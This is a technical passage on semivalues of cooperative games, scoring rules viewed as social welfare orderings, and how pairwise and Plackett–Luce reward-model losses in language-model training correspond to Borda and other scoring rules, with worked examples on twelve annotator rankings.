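The Shapley and Banzhaf values rank the four players in opposite orders. Each player's two payoffs average 875, so a semivalue halfway between the two values would rank all four equally.

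Laruelle and Merlin construct such games by starting with one where a coalition's worth depends only on its size, in this example 175 for single players, 700 for pairs and 1750 for triples, and then changing individual worths slightly. Among the three values that use a single coalition size, changes to single players affect only the first, changes to pairs only the second and changes to triples only the third, so they can choose the three rankings freely. The Shapley payoffs are the plain average of the payoffs from these three values, and the Banzhaf payoffs are an average that counts the pairs twice. If the changes are small enough, the game stays convex.

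Any m − 1 values with linearly independent size weights can give any m − 1 rankings in one game, even if the game must be convex. For semivalues, linear independence of the weights w_s is not enough, because the Shapley and Banzhaf weights for three players are linearly independent but always give the same ranking.

Laruelle and Merlin point out that Saari's corresponding theorem for scoring rules with independent gaps is much harder to prove. In a general game, the worths of pairs can vary independently of the worths of triples, whereas in an election the same rankings determine both.

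*Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices* (Saari and Sieberg, 1999) reports a game with 15 players and more than a trillion strict rankings. The limit is (n − 1)(n − 1)!, the same as in elections. For n = 15, this is about 1.22 trillion, or 14/15 of all possible strict rankings.

These theorems prove that disagreement is possible, but they don't show that it is common or large. In the example above, the Shapley payoffs differ by at most 12 out of 3500. Laruelle and Merlin suspect that strong disagreement may require players who are nearly equal.

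To estimate how often values disagree, Merlin and colleagues study almost symmetrical players, where each coalition's worth is an amount fixed by its size plus a random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the chance that two values order a given pair of players differently is arccos(ρ)/π. Here ρ is the correlation between the difference in the two players' payoffs under one value and the same difference under the other. For the Shapley and Banzhaf values, the chance of disagreement is about 10 per cent with four players and 38 per cent with ten.

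Top-set games produce less disagreement. If all rankings are equally common on average and the electorate is very large, the Shapley value and the Borda count order about 4 per cent of pairs differently with four alternatives and about 20 per cent with ten. An alternative that is often first is also often in the top two and the top three, which tends to help it under both.

### When semivalues agree

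In a weighted majority game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. Replacing a player with one who has more votes never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, so no semivalue ranks a player above another with more votes. Tomiyama proved in 1987 that the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings coincide in these games. *On ordinal equivalence of power measures given by regular semivalues* (Carreras and Freixas, 2008) extended this to all regular semivalues and a larger class of voting games. The Shapley and Banzhaf values ranked the provinces differently under the Canadian amendment proposal, which combined several requirements and can't be written with one set of votes and one quota.

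*On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games* (Freixas, 2010) gives the exact condition under which all regular semivalues rank the players of a general game the same way. Let c_i(k) be the sum of player i's marginal contributions to all coalitions of size k. A semivalue assigns i the sum of w_k c_i(k) over all k. If c_i(k) is at least c_j(k) for every k and larger for at least one, every regular semivalue ranks i above j. If i has the larger sum at one size and j has the larger sum at another, a regular semivalue with nearly all its weight on the first size ranks i higher, and one with nearly all its weight on the second ranks j higher. So all regular semivalues give the same ranking exactly when no player has a larger sum than another at one size and a smaller sum at a different size. Freixas calls such games weakly complete.

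Two larger classes require less agreement. In semicoherent games, all binomial semivalues with q strictly between 0 and 1 give the same ranking, and in coherent games the Shapley and Banzhaf values do. In one of Freixas's examples, a committee has a chair, two deputies and five ordinary members, and a motion needs four of the five ordinary members and either the chair or both deputies. The Shapley value is 33/210 for an ordinary member and 25/210 for the chair, and the Banzhaf value also ranks the ordinary member higher. The whole ranking is the same under both values, so the game is coherent. But if each of the others supports a motion with probability q below 1/3, the chair is more likely to be decisive than an ordinary member, so the ranking changes and the game is not semicoherent.

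T_k(x) is the number of voters with x in their top k. T_m(x) always equals the total number of voters, and we set T_0(x) to that number too. For the top-set game, c_x(k) equals T_k(x) + T_(k+1)(x) minus the number of voters, so it is enough to compare T_1, T_1 + T_2, T_2 + T_3 and T_3.

| Output | T_1 | T_1 + T_2 | T_2 + T_3 | T_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| b | 4 | 13 | 18 | 9 |
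| c | 0 | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| d | 3 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

Outputs a and b each beat d in every column, so every semivalue ranks both above d. The order of each of the other four pairs depends on the semivalue.

Even when all semivalues agree, they can miss information about a game. In the July 2026 preprint *What Semivalues Cannot See*, Fried measures how much information all semivalues together contain. For n players, they determine n² − n + 1 independent numbers, while a game has 2^n − 1. That is 13 out of 15 for four players, but only 91 out of 1023 for ten. From four players on, two different convex games can have the same payoffs under every semivalue. The same can happen with five-player voting rules, although Fried's complete search found no case involving a weighted majority game.

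Payoffs in the top-set game don't show which pairs of outputs people like together. Suppose that in one profile, one annotator ranks the outputs a b c d and another ranks them d c b a, while in a second profile the rankings are a c b d and d b c a. Each output takes the same places in both profiles, so every scoring rule gives it the same total and every semivalue gives it the same payoff. But the annotators' top pairs are {a, b} and {c, d} in the first profile, and {a, c} and {b, d} in the second. A developer who wanted to show users two outputs at once would need to know these pairs, and no choice of weights can recover them from the payoffs.

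## Scoring rules as social welfare orderings

A scoring rule uses only the list of places that each alternative takes in the rankings. In welfare economics, a social welfare ordering ranks similar lists (u_1, ..., u_n), where u_i measures how well off person i is.

We can apply this idea to rankings in two ways, both of which lead to scoring rules. We can treat an alternative's place in a voter's ranking as the level of welfare the voter gets from it. The gaps between scores then reflect an attitude to inequality. Or we can treat the place as evidence about an unobserved utility and look for the alternative with the highest expected welfare, in which case the gaps also depend on how utilities vary.

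### Places as levels of welfare

An alternative in place k has level m − k, the number of alternatives the voter ranks below it. In the twelve rankings, the list of levels for output b contains four 3s, five 2s and three 0s, and the list for c contains seven 2s and five 1s. Four conditions on the ordering of such lists are common.

- Anonymity: exchanging two people's levels makes no difference.
- Pareto: raising one person's level without lowering anyone else's makes a list better.
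- Separability: people who have the same level in both lists don't affect the comparison.
- Continuity: if one list is better than another, it stays better after small enough changes in the levels.

Suppose there are at least three people and levels can take any value in an interval. A complete and transitive ordering then satisfies all four conditions if and only if it ranks lists by

φ(u_1) + φ(u_2) + ... + φ(u_n)

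for some continuous, strictly increasing function φ. Gérard Debreu published the additive representation behind this theorem in 1960, and Terence Gorman showed in 1968 that weaker separability conditions are enough. The theorem needs three people because with two, separability already follows from Pareto.

Applied to places, the sum is a scoring rule with s_k = φ(m − k). Every score vector with strictly decreasing points arises in this way. Plurality and 2-approval violate Pareto, because an alternative can move up between places with equal scores without gaining points. They qualify only if Pareto is weakened to require that a gain for one person never counts against an alternative.

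The theorem assumes a continuum of levels, but the four places are separate steps, so continuity doesn't constrain the ordering. We can avoid this problem by letting the number of voters vary. By anonymity, only the number of voters at each place matters. By separability, we can delete a voter from each list whenever both are at the same place, so the comparison of x and y depends only on the differences d_k = n_k(x) − n_k(y). If x beats y and x′ beats y′, the merged list of x and x′ beats that of y and x′, which beats that of y and y′. The sum of two favourable differences is therefore favourable. If enough copies of any advantage also outweigh any fixed disadvantage, Otto Hölder's 1901 theorem on ordered groups provides points s_k such that x is better exactly when Σ s_k d_k > 0. We assume that only places matter, whereas Smith and Young derive this from their axioms.

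Separability lets us cancel five second places from both b and c. This leaves b with four first and three last places, and c with two second and five third places. The remaining levels add up to 12 for b and 9 for c, but c's are much more equal.

Seven of the twelve annotators prefer d to a, but d can never beat a under anonymity and Pareto. Anonymity lets us sort each output's places from best to worst. In the sorted lists, a's place is at least as good as d's at every point and better at some, so a ranks above d by Pareto. The sorting compares one annotator's place for a with a different annotator's place for d, so the argument depends on places having the same value for everyone.

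### Aversion to inequality

Suppose one voter has an alternative in place i and another has it in a worse place j, at least two places lower. The first voter moves it down one place and the second moves it up one. Its average place stays the same, but the two places are now closer together or equal. The change in its points is

(s_(i+1) − s_i) + (s_(j−1) − s_j) = g_(j−1) − g_i.

A scoring rule therefore never penalises such a move exactly when

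g_1 ≤ g_2 ≤ ... ≤ g_(m−1),

so that the gaps never shrink towards the bottom. Economists call the corresponding condition on incomes the Pigou–Dalton principle. Strictly growing gaps reward every equalising move. Borda is indifferent to all of them, and plurality penalises those that cost an alternative a first place.

In the twelve rankings, this condition fixes the order of every pair except b and c. For example, c's total minus a's is −5 g_1 + 2 g_2 + 4 g_3. If the gaps never shrink, this is at least g_1, and it is positive even when g_1 is zero. Similar calculations put b above a and a above d. Aversion to inequality therefore leaves two of the six strict orders that this profile allows.

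It also prevents an alternative that more than half the voters rank last from winning. Such an alternative averages less than (s_1 + s_m)/2 points per voter. When the gaps between consecutive scores never shrink from first place to last, the average score over all places is at least (s_1 + s_m)/2, so the alternative's total is below average and it can't win.

A further condition, independence of the common zero, reduces the degree of aversion to a single number. It requires that adding the same amount to every level in both lists not change their order. For instance, it doesn't matter whether we record a javelin throw as 95 metres or as 3.48 metres short of the world record. A theorem from a 1991 book by Hervé Moulin shows that this condition and those above leave only the orderings that add up p^u for some p > 1, u itself, or −p^u for some p < 1. Kondratev and colleagues use the theorem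 to evaluate athletes' measured performances.

When this is applied to places instead of metres, each gap is p times the one below it. This gives the geometric scoring rules, which were derived earlier from the axioms on unanimous winners and losers and from the binomial semivalues of the top-set game. Values of p below 1 express aversion to inequality and correspond to q above 1/2 in the top-set game.

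The top-set game allows every scoring rule in which the gaps between consecutive places never shrink going down the ranking, but with four alternatives its Shapley value does not give such a rule. The Shapley points are proportional to 4, 2, 1 and −1, so the gaps are proportional to 2, 1 and 2. A first and a third place together therefore earn more than two second places, but a second and a last place earn less than two third places.

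In the best-member game, the gaps between a semivalue's consecutive scores never grow as we move down the ranking. Adding the condition for aversion to inequality leaves only equal gaps. Borda is therefore the only rule from that game that never penalises an equalising move, though it never rewards one either.

### Leximin as a limit

The leximin ordering gives absolute priority to the worst off. It compares the lowest level in each list, then the second lowest, and so on until the levels differ. When the levels are places in a ranking, the alternative with fewer last places wins. If the numbers are equal, the one with fewer second-to-last places wins, and so on up the ranking. In the twelve rankings, leximin gives the order c, b, a, d.

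With three or more alternatives, no single score vector reproduces leximin for electorates of every size. Suppose N voters rank x first and one voter ranks it last, while all N + 1 voters rank y second to last. Leximin puts y ahead however large N is. Under a scoring rule, x's total minus y's is

N (s_1 − s_(m−1)) − g_(m−1),

which becomes positive for large N if s_1 is larger than s_(m−1). If they are equal, the rule is antiplurality, which can't separate two alternatives without last places. Leximin satisfies anonymity, Pareto and separability, so what it lacks is continuity.

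If there are at most n voters, steep enough scores do reproduce leximin. It is enough for each gap to be n times the one above it. When x and y have equally many voters in the places below some point and x has an advantage there, y can have at most n − 1 more voters than x in the top p places for any smaller p. The smaller gaps then add up to too little to reverse the advantage, because

(n − 1)(1 + n + ... + n^(k−2)) = n^(k−1) − 1 < n^(k−1).

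With twelve annotators and four outputs, the gaps between consecutive ranks can be 1, 12 and 144, so first to last place earn 157, 156, 144 and 0 points. Output c gets 1812 points, b 1408, a 1217 and d 1047, which matches the leximin order. With a thirteenth annotator, the same points can give a different order from leximin. If twelve annotators rank x first and one ranks it last, while all thirteen rank y third, x wins by 1884 points to 1872. Yet y is higher in the leximin order, because nobody ranks it last.

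The geometric rules approach leximin as p goes to 0. For a fixed electorate, they match leximin at some positive p, but a larger electorate may need a smaller p.

### Places as evidence of utility

Suppose voters have utilities, but the rule can use only their rankings. In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) assume that every voter's utility for every alternative is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that utilities are comparable between people. They call a rule optimal if, for every profile, it chooses the alternatives with the highest expected welfare given the rankings.

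They prove that, for the sum of utilities and any number of voters, the optimal rule is the scoring rule from the first section, in which the points for a place equal its average utility. A ranking shows which of a voter's utilities belongs to which alternative, but not how large they are, so the expected utility of an alternative in place k is that of the k-th highest of m draws. We can add these expectations over all voters.

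Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, assume less. They draw each voter's whole list of utilities independently from one neutral distribution (one that doesn't change when the alternatives are renamed), so a voter's utilities for different alternatives may depend on each other. They use Young's theorem to prove that the optimal rule must still be a scoring rule. Unpublished work by Robert Weber from 1978 had shown that Borda is asymptotically the best scoring rule for independent uniform utilities. Boutilier and colleagues show that it is exactly optimal among all rules in that case, though by a somewhat different measure.

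The difference between the two sets of assumptions affects which score vectors can be optimal. With a neutral distribution, any strictly decreasing vector can be. We only have to give each voter the utilities s_1, ..., s_m in random order. Independent draws are more restrictive. The gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest utilities is the length of the range of levels u that exactly k utilities exceed. If F(u) is the probability that a utility is at most u, the expected gap is

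g_k = C(m, k) ∫ (1 − F(u))^k F(u)^(m−k) du.

For four alternatives, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives 4 g_2² ≤ 9 g_1 g_3, so g_2 is at most three quarters of g_1 + g_3. Every such rule therefore also comes from a semivalue of the top-set game, and 2-approval can't be optimal. But 2-approval can come arbitrarily close to optimal under a neutral distribution, for example if each voter likes exactly two of the four alternatives and the remaining differences in utility are tiny.

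The distribution of utilities determines how the scores are spaced. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that the gaps between consecutive scores grow towards the bottom of the ranking if the density is rising and shrink if it is falling. A rising density means that most alternatives are good, so the top few are close together and the important differences are near the bottom, whereas it matters more which one is best when most are poor. The first and last gaps are large if utilities are concentrated in the middle, and the middle gaps are large if utilities are polarised.

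For four alternatives with utilities uniform between 0 and 1, the expected utilities from first to last place are 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which are Borda points on a different scale. The expected total utilities across the twelve annotators are 6.0 for a, 6.8 for b, 6.2 for c and 5.0 for d.

Exponential utilities with mean 1 are memoryless, so if k utilities exceed some level, the lowest of them exceeds it by 1/k on average. The expected gaps between consecutive places, from first to last, are therefore 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The expected utility in last place is 1/4, so the score vector is (25, 13, 7, 3)/12. This is the Shapley vector of the best-member game, so each of the four outputs' Shapley payoff in that game equals its expected sum of exponential utilities.

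### Estimating the scores from data

In sport, the underlying quantity is often measurable. Kondratev and colleagues computed scores for the men's 100 metres from six races of the 2015 Diamond League. For each place, they averaged how many seconds the runners finished behind the world record time of 9.58 seconds. The average was 0.28 seconds for first place and 0.63 for eighth. Rescaled to run from 100 to 0, the scores for the eight places are 100, 73, 59, 49, 42, 27, 11 and 0.

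These scores suit an organiser who cares about average performance. With p = 100, which makes one extra second of speed worth a hundred times as much, the scores become 100, 51, 34, 26, 20, 11, 5 and 0. An organiser who wants exceptional times would therefore choose scores closer to plurality. Kondratev and colleagues found that p = 1 closely approximates the official biathlon scores, while p = 1.4 fits both the points and the prize money of professional golf.

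When only a sample of utilities is available, Boutilier and colleagues search for the scoring vector that performs best on that sample. They prove that even closely approximating the best vector is computationally hard, but a mixed integer program solves the problem in practice.

Boutilier and colleagues also study the case where nothing is known about the distribution. They define distortion as the ratio of the best alternative's welfare to that of the chosen one, in the worst case consistent with the rankings. For some profiles, every rule, even a randomised one, has a distortion at least on the order of √m. A randomised rule that comes close to this limit is too based on a score vector, with points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They consider worst-case analysis the least practical of their three approaches.

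### Other welfare functions

Armstrong and Mattei keep the assumption of independent draws from a neutral distribution, exclude ties and replace the sum of utilities with a power mean,

W = ((u_1^τ + ... + u_n^τ)/n)^(1/τ).

The exponent τ determines how W responds to inequality. At τ = 1, W is the average utility. As τ approaches 0, W approaches the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, which is low if anyone's utility is close to zero. W approaches the lowest utility as τ goes to minus infinity and the highest utility as τ goes to infinity.

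Their main theorem gives the best score for place k as the expected transformed utility there,

s_k = E[ψ(U_(k))], where ψ(u) = (u^τ − 1)/τ, or log u if τ = 0,

and U_(k) is the k-th highest of a voter's utilities. For any finite τ, and provided that certain moments of the distribution are finite, this rule is asymptotically optimal among all rules. No other score vector is, apart from rescaled versions.

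For τ = 1 the result is exact for any number of voters. Nash welfare also has an exactly optimal score vector, but it depends on the number of voters:

s_k = n log E[U_(k)^(1/n)].

This works because the expected product of independent terms is the product of their expectations, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. For other exponents, the root 1/τ prevents W from splitting into one term per voter. But with many voters, W is nearly linear in the average transformed utility. The remaining error shrinks faster than 1/√n, the rate at which the differences in welfare between scoring rules shrink.

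Under these assumptions, every rule, even a random choice, has the same expected welfare in the limit. Armstrong and Mattei therefore define a rule as asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the optimum, divided by the shortfall of a random choice, goes to zero.

For uniform utilities and four alternatives, the formula gives gaps proportional to

(1+τ)(2+τ)/6, (1+τ)/2 and 1.

Under Nash welfare the gaps are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so c gets 15.5 points above the last-place baseline, b 14.8, a 12.2 and d 9.5. This puts c first, whereas the sum of the same utilities puts b first. The exact vector for twelve annotators has gaps of about 0.33, 0.49 and 0.96, and c still wins. With the asymptotic scores, c wins for τ between −1/2 and about 0.21, b wins from there to about 10.5, and a wins above that. The theorem's conditions fail for τ below −1/2.

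| Utilities | Welfare | Gaps (g_1, g_2, g_3) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Sum | (1, 1, 1)/5 | b, c, a, d |
| Exponential | Sum | (1, 1/2, 1/3) | b, a, c, d |
| Close to 0 or 1, equally often | Sum | (4, 6, 4)/16 | b, c, a, d |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Nash | (1/3, 1/2, 1) | c, b, a, d |
| Exponential | Nash | (0.68, 0.71, 1.15) | b, c, a, d |

In both Nash rows, the gaps between consecutive scores grow towards the bottom of the ranking, but with exponential utilities they don't grow enough to put c first. We can't infer a designer's attitude to inequality from the score vector alone, because the same growing gaps can come from concern for dissatisfied annotators or from a belief that most outputs are good and a few are terrible.

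### The worst-off voter

The theorem does not cover the case where τ is minus infinity and welfare is the lowest utility. For any threshold x, the probability that every voter gets more than x from an alternative is a product over voters, so its logarithm is a sum of points. But the points change with x, and the expected minimum is an integral of this probability over all thresholds. Apesteguia and colleagues find that the optimal rule is only approximately a scoring rule, whose scores are the utilitarian ones shifted towards antiplurality.

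Armstrong and Mattei prove that antiplurality is the only asymptotically optimal scoring rule when utilities are drawn independently from a distribution with a finite mean and a positive, continuous density at its lowest value. In a large electorate, an alternative's least satisfied voter is almost always someone who ranks it last. Each additional last place adds another chance of a very low utility, so the best choice is the alternative with the fewest last places.

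If places were the welfare levels, a single last place would give the lowest possible minimum, so a, b and d would tie on the minimum. If the places instead reflect uniformly distributed utilities, c has an expected minimum of about 0.16 across the twelve annotators, and b, with three last places, has less than half of that.

If the winner is instead drawn by lottery, with each alternative's chance proportional to its points, the opposite rule, plurality, maximises expected welfare for every exponent. Under plurality, this lottery is equivalent to picking a voter at random and choosing that voter's favourite. Under these assumptions, an alternative's place in one voter's ranking gives no information about the other voters' utilities, so giving any chance to lower-placed alternatives only reduces expected welfare.

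### When voters resemble each other

Neutrality and independence together make all rankings equally likely, which is a poor description of annotators who judge the same text. Four outputs have 24 possible rankings, and under these assumptions the chance that twelve annotators would use at most three of them is about three in a hundred million. The running profile is therefore strong evidence against the assumptions. If some outputs are better than others, one annotator's ranking also tells us something about another's utilities.

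Armstrong and Mattei relax the assumptions by simulating elections with 100 voters and 20 alternatives. In one family of distributions, based on the Plackett–Luce model, some alternatives tend to be better for everybody. In another, voters and alternatives are random points in a space, and utility falls with distance. For each setting, they search for good score vectors on 20,000 profiles and test the best one on 20,000 others. They measure welfare on a scale from 0, for a random winner, to 1, for the best alternative.

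None of the familiar score vectors comes close to the optimum in all settings. Even with neutral and independent utilities, each is significantly worse than the theoretical vector for at least some exponents. When alternatives differ strongly in quality, almost every rule except antiplurality does well. When voters and alternatives are spread through a cube, Borda performs almost as well as the optimised vector at every exponent. In most other spatial settings, the best vectors have shapes that the theory doesn't predict. These results concern the best scoring rule, and another kind of rule may do better when the assumptions fail.

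### Are places comparable between people?

A scoring rule gives the same points to every annotator's second choice, though one annotator may consider theirs excellent and another may consider theirs barely acceptable. Boutilier and colleagues accept that comparing utilities between people is not always valid, so they restrict their approach to settings, such as electronic commerce, where they think such comparisons are at least approximately valid.

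Using utilities directly doesn't avoid the problem. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider people with different reward functions who need one joint policy. Doubling one person's rewards doesn't change what that person prefers, but it can change which policy has the highest total reward. Rules based on ranks, such as Borda, aren't affected by such changes because they put every person's ranking on the same scale. Choosing that scale decides how much each person counts without measuring how strongly they care.

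Suppose that utilities are uniform, except that each annotator's utilities are multiplied by a private factor. If the factors are independent draws unrelated to the rankings, the distribution remains neutral. Every expected score is multiplied by the same average factor, so Borda still maximises the expected sum.

The result can change if strength of feeling is correlated with opinion. Suppose the five annotators who rank the outputs a b c d have a factor of w, and the other seven have a factor of 1. Weighted by these factors, the Borda score of a is 15w + 3 and that of b is 10w + 12. Output a has the highest expected sum when w exceeds 1.8, but no one could detect this from the rankings.

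Such factors don't change how Nash welfare orders the outputs, because multiplying one annotator's utilities by w multiplies every output's product of utilities by w. The case for c under Nash welfare therefore doesn't require annotators to care equally, but each annotator's utilities need a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to them can change the order.

Places can also be more comparable across contests than the measurements behind them. In the 2015 Diamond League, the winner in New York finished 0.54 seconds behind the world record, and the last runner in Doha finished 0.56 seconds behind it. Kondratev and colleagues mention wind, rain and heat as reasons to prefer places in such cases. A similar argument applies to annotators if one marks strictly and another leniently.

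An output's place also depends on which other outputs are available. If output d is removed, Borda ties a and b, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. This is a serious difficulty if places are levels of welfare, since removing d shouldn't make anyone worse off with b. It is easier to explain if places are evidence of utility. Kondratev and colleagues describe the disqualified biathlete as a measuring stick for her two rivals, and d plays the same role for a and b. Someone who wants the best estimate of the annotators' utilities should therefore keep the full rankings even after withdrawing d.

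## How training on ranked outputs applies a scoring rule

Developers with several full rankings of the same m outputs can train a reward model by splitting each ranking into pairs, training on points assigned to each place, or fitting a probability model to each ranking as a whole. Splitting into pairs orders the outputs by Borda score, and training on points can produce any scoring rule. The usual probability model starts out like a scoring rule that penalises last places heavily, but its final result doesn't follow any scoring rule.

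### Splitting a ranking into pairs

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine outputs at a time and trained a reward model on all the pairs in each ranking. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls pairwise judgements the standard method when a language model acts as the judge, and names Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 as models trained with them.

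The usual loss for pairs comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers output x to output y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward. For each recorded preference, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.

Suppose n annotators each rank all m outputs, so that every pair is compared n times, and suppose the model can give each output any reward. As before, h(x, y) is the number of annotators who prefer x to y. The derivative of the loss on this pair with respect to r(x) is n σ(r(x) − r(y)) − h(x, y). At the minimum, these derivatives sum to zero over all rivals y, so

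Σ h(x, y) = n Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is x's Borda total. The right side omits the term for y = x, which is n/2 for every output. With that term added, the right side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every output. The output with the higher Borda total therefore has the higher reward, and outputs with equal totals have equal rewards.

For the twelve rankings, the fitted rewards, shifted to average zero, are about 0.00 for a, 0.34 for b, 0.09 for c and −0.43 for d. Output b gets the highest reward although eight of the twelve annotators prefer a to b. If a and b were the only outputs, a's fitted reward would be higher than b's by log(8/4), or about 0.69. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting* that the loss always follows the majority on a single pair. With four outputs, each reward has to fit three pairs at once, and b's 9 to 3 wins over c and d outweigh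 its defeat by a.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) first connected this kind of training with the Borda count in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied hidden context, meaning anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which annotator made the judgement. When judgements differ because of hidden context, standard preference learning combines them by a Borda-like rule. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine opinions.

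The proof above assumes a complete set of comparisons, unrestricted rewards and a loss that has a minimum. If all annotators rank one output first, no minimum exists, because raising that output's reward always lowers the loss further.

An exact match with Borda also requires a special property of the logistic loss, whose derivative for a pair separates into the observed count and a term that depends only on the rewards. The exponential loss, e^(r(y) − r(x)) for a preference of x over y, matches Borda only approximately, though An and colleagues also class it as "Borda-like". Suppose three annotators rank a b c, two b a c, two b c a and three c a b. Borda ties a and b at 11 points, while the exponential loss gives b a reward about 0.003 higher than a. Since the loss uses only pairwise counts, and Borda is the only scoring rule that depends on these alone, the exponential loss doesn't follow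 any scoring rule exactly.

### Training on points for places

A developer who wants a different score vector can assign the points directly. Each voter's ranking then gives a list of points, one per alternative. Fujishige and Nakada prove that for any score vector, the list of average points is the unique least squares solution, meaning that it has the smallest total squared distance from all the voters' lists.

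Their theorem is about voting, but training a reward model with squared error solves the same problem. If the model is trained to predict the points for an output's place in each ranking, and can give each output any reward, the reward that minimizes the error for output x is its average points, S(x)/n. On the twelve rankings, the highest reward therefore goes to c under antiplurality points and to a under plurality points.

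This method can also produce 2-approval, which no semivalue of the top-set game can produce. But it requires squared error, because training on the absolute error produces the median instead of the mean, and under Borda points the median ties b with c and a with d.

It is also possible to keep the logistic loss on pairs and still choose the score vector. Instead of recording that x in place k certainly beats y in place l, the developer can set the target probability to

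1/2 + (s_k − s_l) / (2(s_1 − s_m)).

The sum of these targets over all rivals is a constant plus a positive multiple of x's points, so by the earlier argument the rewards follow the chosen score vector. For 2-approval, the target is 1 when x is in the top two and y isn't, and 1/2 when both or neither are.

Some training methods convert places directly into rewards and don't fit a reward model. Liu and colleagues test a method in which a language model ranks m outputs and each receives

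1 − 2(k − 1)/(m − 1)

for place k. With four outputs, the rewards are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. The gaps are equal, so this is Borda. *RPRO* (2025), which trains models to answer medical questions, also uses rewards that are linear in rank, alongside a pairwise loss.

Liu and colleagues compare this with a pairwise method that rewards an output with its win rate, the share of other outputs that the judge considers worse. If the judge's answers contain no ties or cycles, the win rate is the output's Borda points divided by m − 1. Both methods then apply the same scoring rule, and any difference in results comes from how they question the judge. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters scored 51.6 on the Arena-Hard benchmark after training on win rates and 49.4 after training on whole rankings. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9 and 50.8, respectively. These are averages over five runs, with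 standard deviations of about one point. On the second turn of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the larger model did better with whole rankings.

Language models sometimes give cyclic answers. With four outputs per prompt, Liu and colleagues found cycles in 5.0 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Their method removes comparisons that conflict with an approximate Kemeny ranking and then counts wins minus losses, so it also gives Borda rewards when there are no cycles or ties. The method raised the larger model's Arena-Hard score to 52.9.

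### The Plackett–Luce loss

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator chooses the best output, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to e^r. If r_k is the reward of the output in place k, the probability of the whole ranking is the product of

e^(r_k) / (e^(r_k) + e^(r_(k+1)) + ... + e^(r_m))

over all places k. The loss is minus the logarithm of this product. With two outputs, it is the Bradley–Terry loss.

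Suppose training starts with equal rewards. At the j-th choice, m − j + 1 outputs remain, and the model gives each the same probability. An output in place p takes part in the first p choices and wins only the last of them. The first gradient step therefore changes its reward in proportion to

1 − (1/m + 1/(m−1) + ... + 1/(m−p+1)).

For four outputs, these values are 3/4, 5/12, −1/12 and −13/12 from first to last place, with gaps of 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The first step applies a scoring rule with the same gaps as the rule that was asymptotically optimal for Nash welfare with uniform utilities. On the twelve rankings, it therefore raises c most. With the pairwise loss, the first step is proportional to each output's Borda total minus the average, so it raises b most.

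If we minimise the Plackett–Luce loss completely, c loses its lead and b finishes slightly ahead. The table compares the results, and the values in each row average zero.

| Training on the twelve rankings | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, fully fitted | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.09 | −0.43 |
| Borda points, squared error | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Plackett–Luce, first step per annotator | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.21 | −0.29 |
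| Plackett–Luce, fully fitted | −0.13 | 0.32 | 0.26 | −0.45 |

Stopping training early, or strongly penalising large rewards, can therefore make c the best output, even though the same data and loss would otherwise favour b.

The fully fitted model is not a scoring rule with different gaps, because it violates reinforcement, which every scoring rule satisfies. Suppose two annotators rank three outputs a b c, and one ranks them c b a. The fitted Plackett–Luce rewards put a above b by about 0.25. Four more annotators then join, two ranking the outputs c a b and two ranking them c b a. Together, these four treat a and b alike, so under any scoring rule they add the same points to both. Yet in the fit to all seven rankings, b is above a by about 0.08. Borda keeps a ahead, by 4 points to 3 in the first group and by 6 to 5 in the merged one.

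With three outputs, we can see what changes. When a and b have nearly equal rewards, the fit compares them by

ρ T_1 + T_2,

where T_1 counts first places, T_2 counts places in the top two, and ρ is the fitted probability that either of them beats c. The gaps are in effect ρ and 1. If c is very weak, ρ is close to 1 and the comparison is nearly Borda. If c is very strong, ρ is close to 0 and the comparison approaches antiplurality. In the example, ρ is roughly three quarters for the first three annotators and a third for all seven. The rival's strength determines how much a first place counts.

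The difference between the two losses matters only when the data don't fit the Plackett–Luce model. If they did fit, the probabilities for pairs would follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards, so both losses would recover the same order given enough data. But rankings from groups of annotators with different opinions generally don't fit the model.

### Comparing whole rankings with pairs

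*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026) compares the two losses on the same rankings. The study trains a simulated robot arm on three tasks. In each round of training, GPT-5.6 Luna receives four groups of three, four or five images and ranks the images in each group by how close the robot is to completing the task. One reward model learns from the full rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss, and another uses the Bradley–Terry loss to learn from all the pairs in those rankings.

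Each setting has five runs. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with the Plackett–Luce result first and the result for split pairs second.

| Images per ranking | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74, 83 | 40, 44 | 22, 36 |
| 4 | 86, 84 | 48, 52 | 41, 45 |
| 5 | 81, 89 | 54, 47 | 26, 7 |

Splitting the rankings gave the higher average in six of the nine comparisons. The largest difference, with five images on the button task, favoured Plackett–Luce. Its p-value was 0.045, but this rose to 0.405 after correction for nine comparisons. Success varied greatly between runs, so five runs could easily be too few to detect a useful difference.

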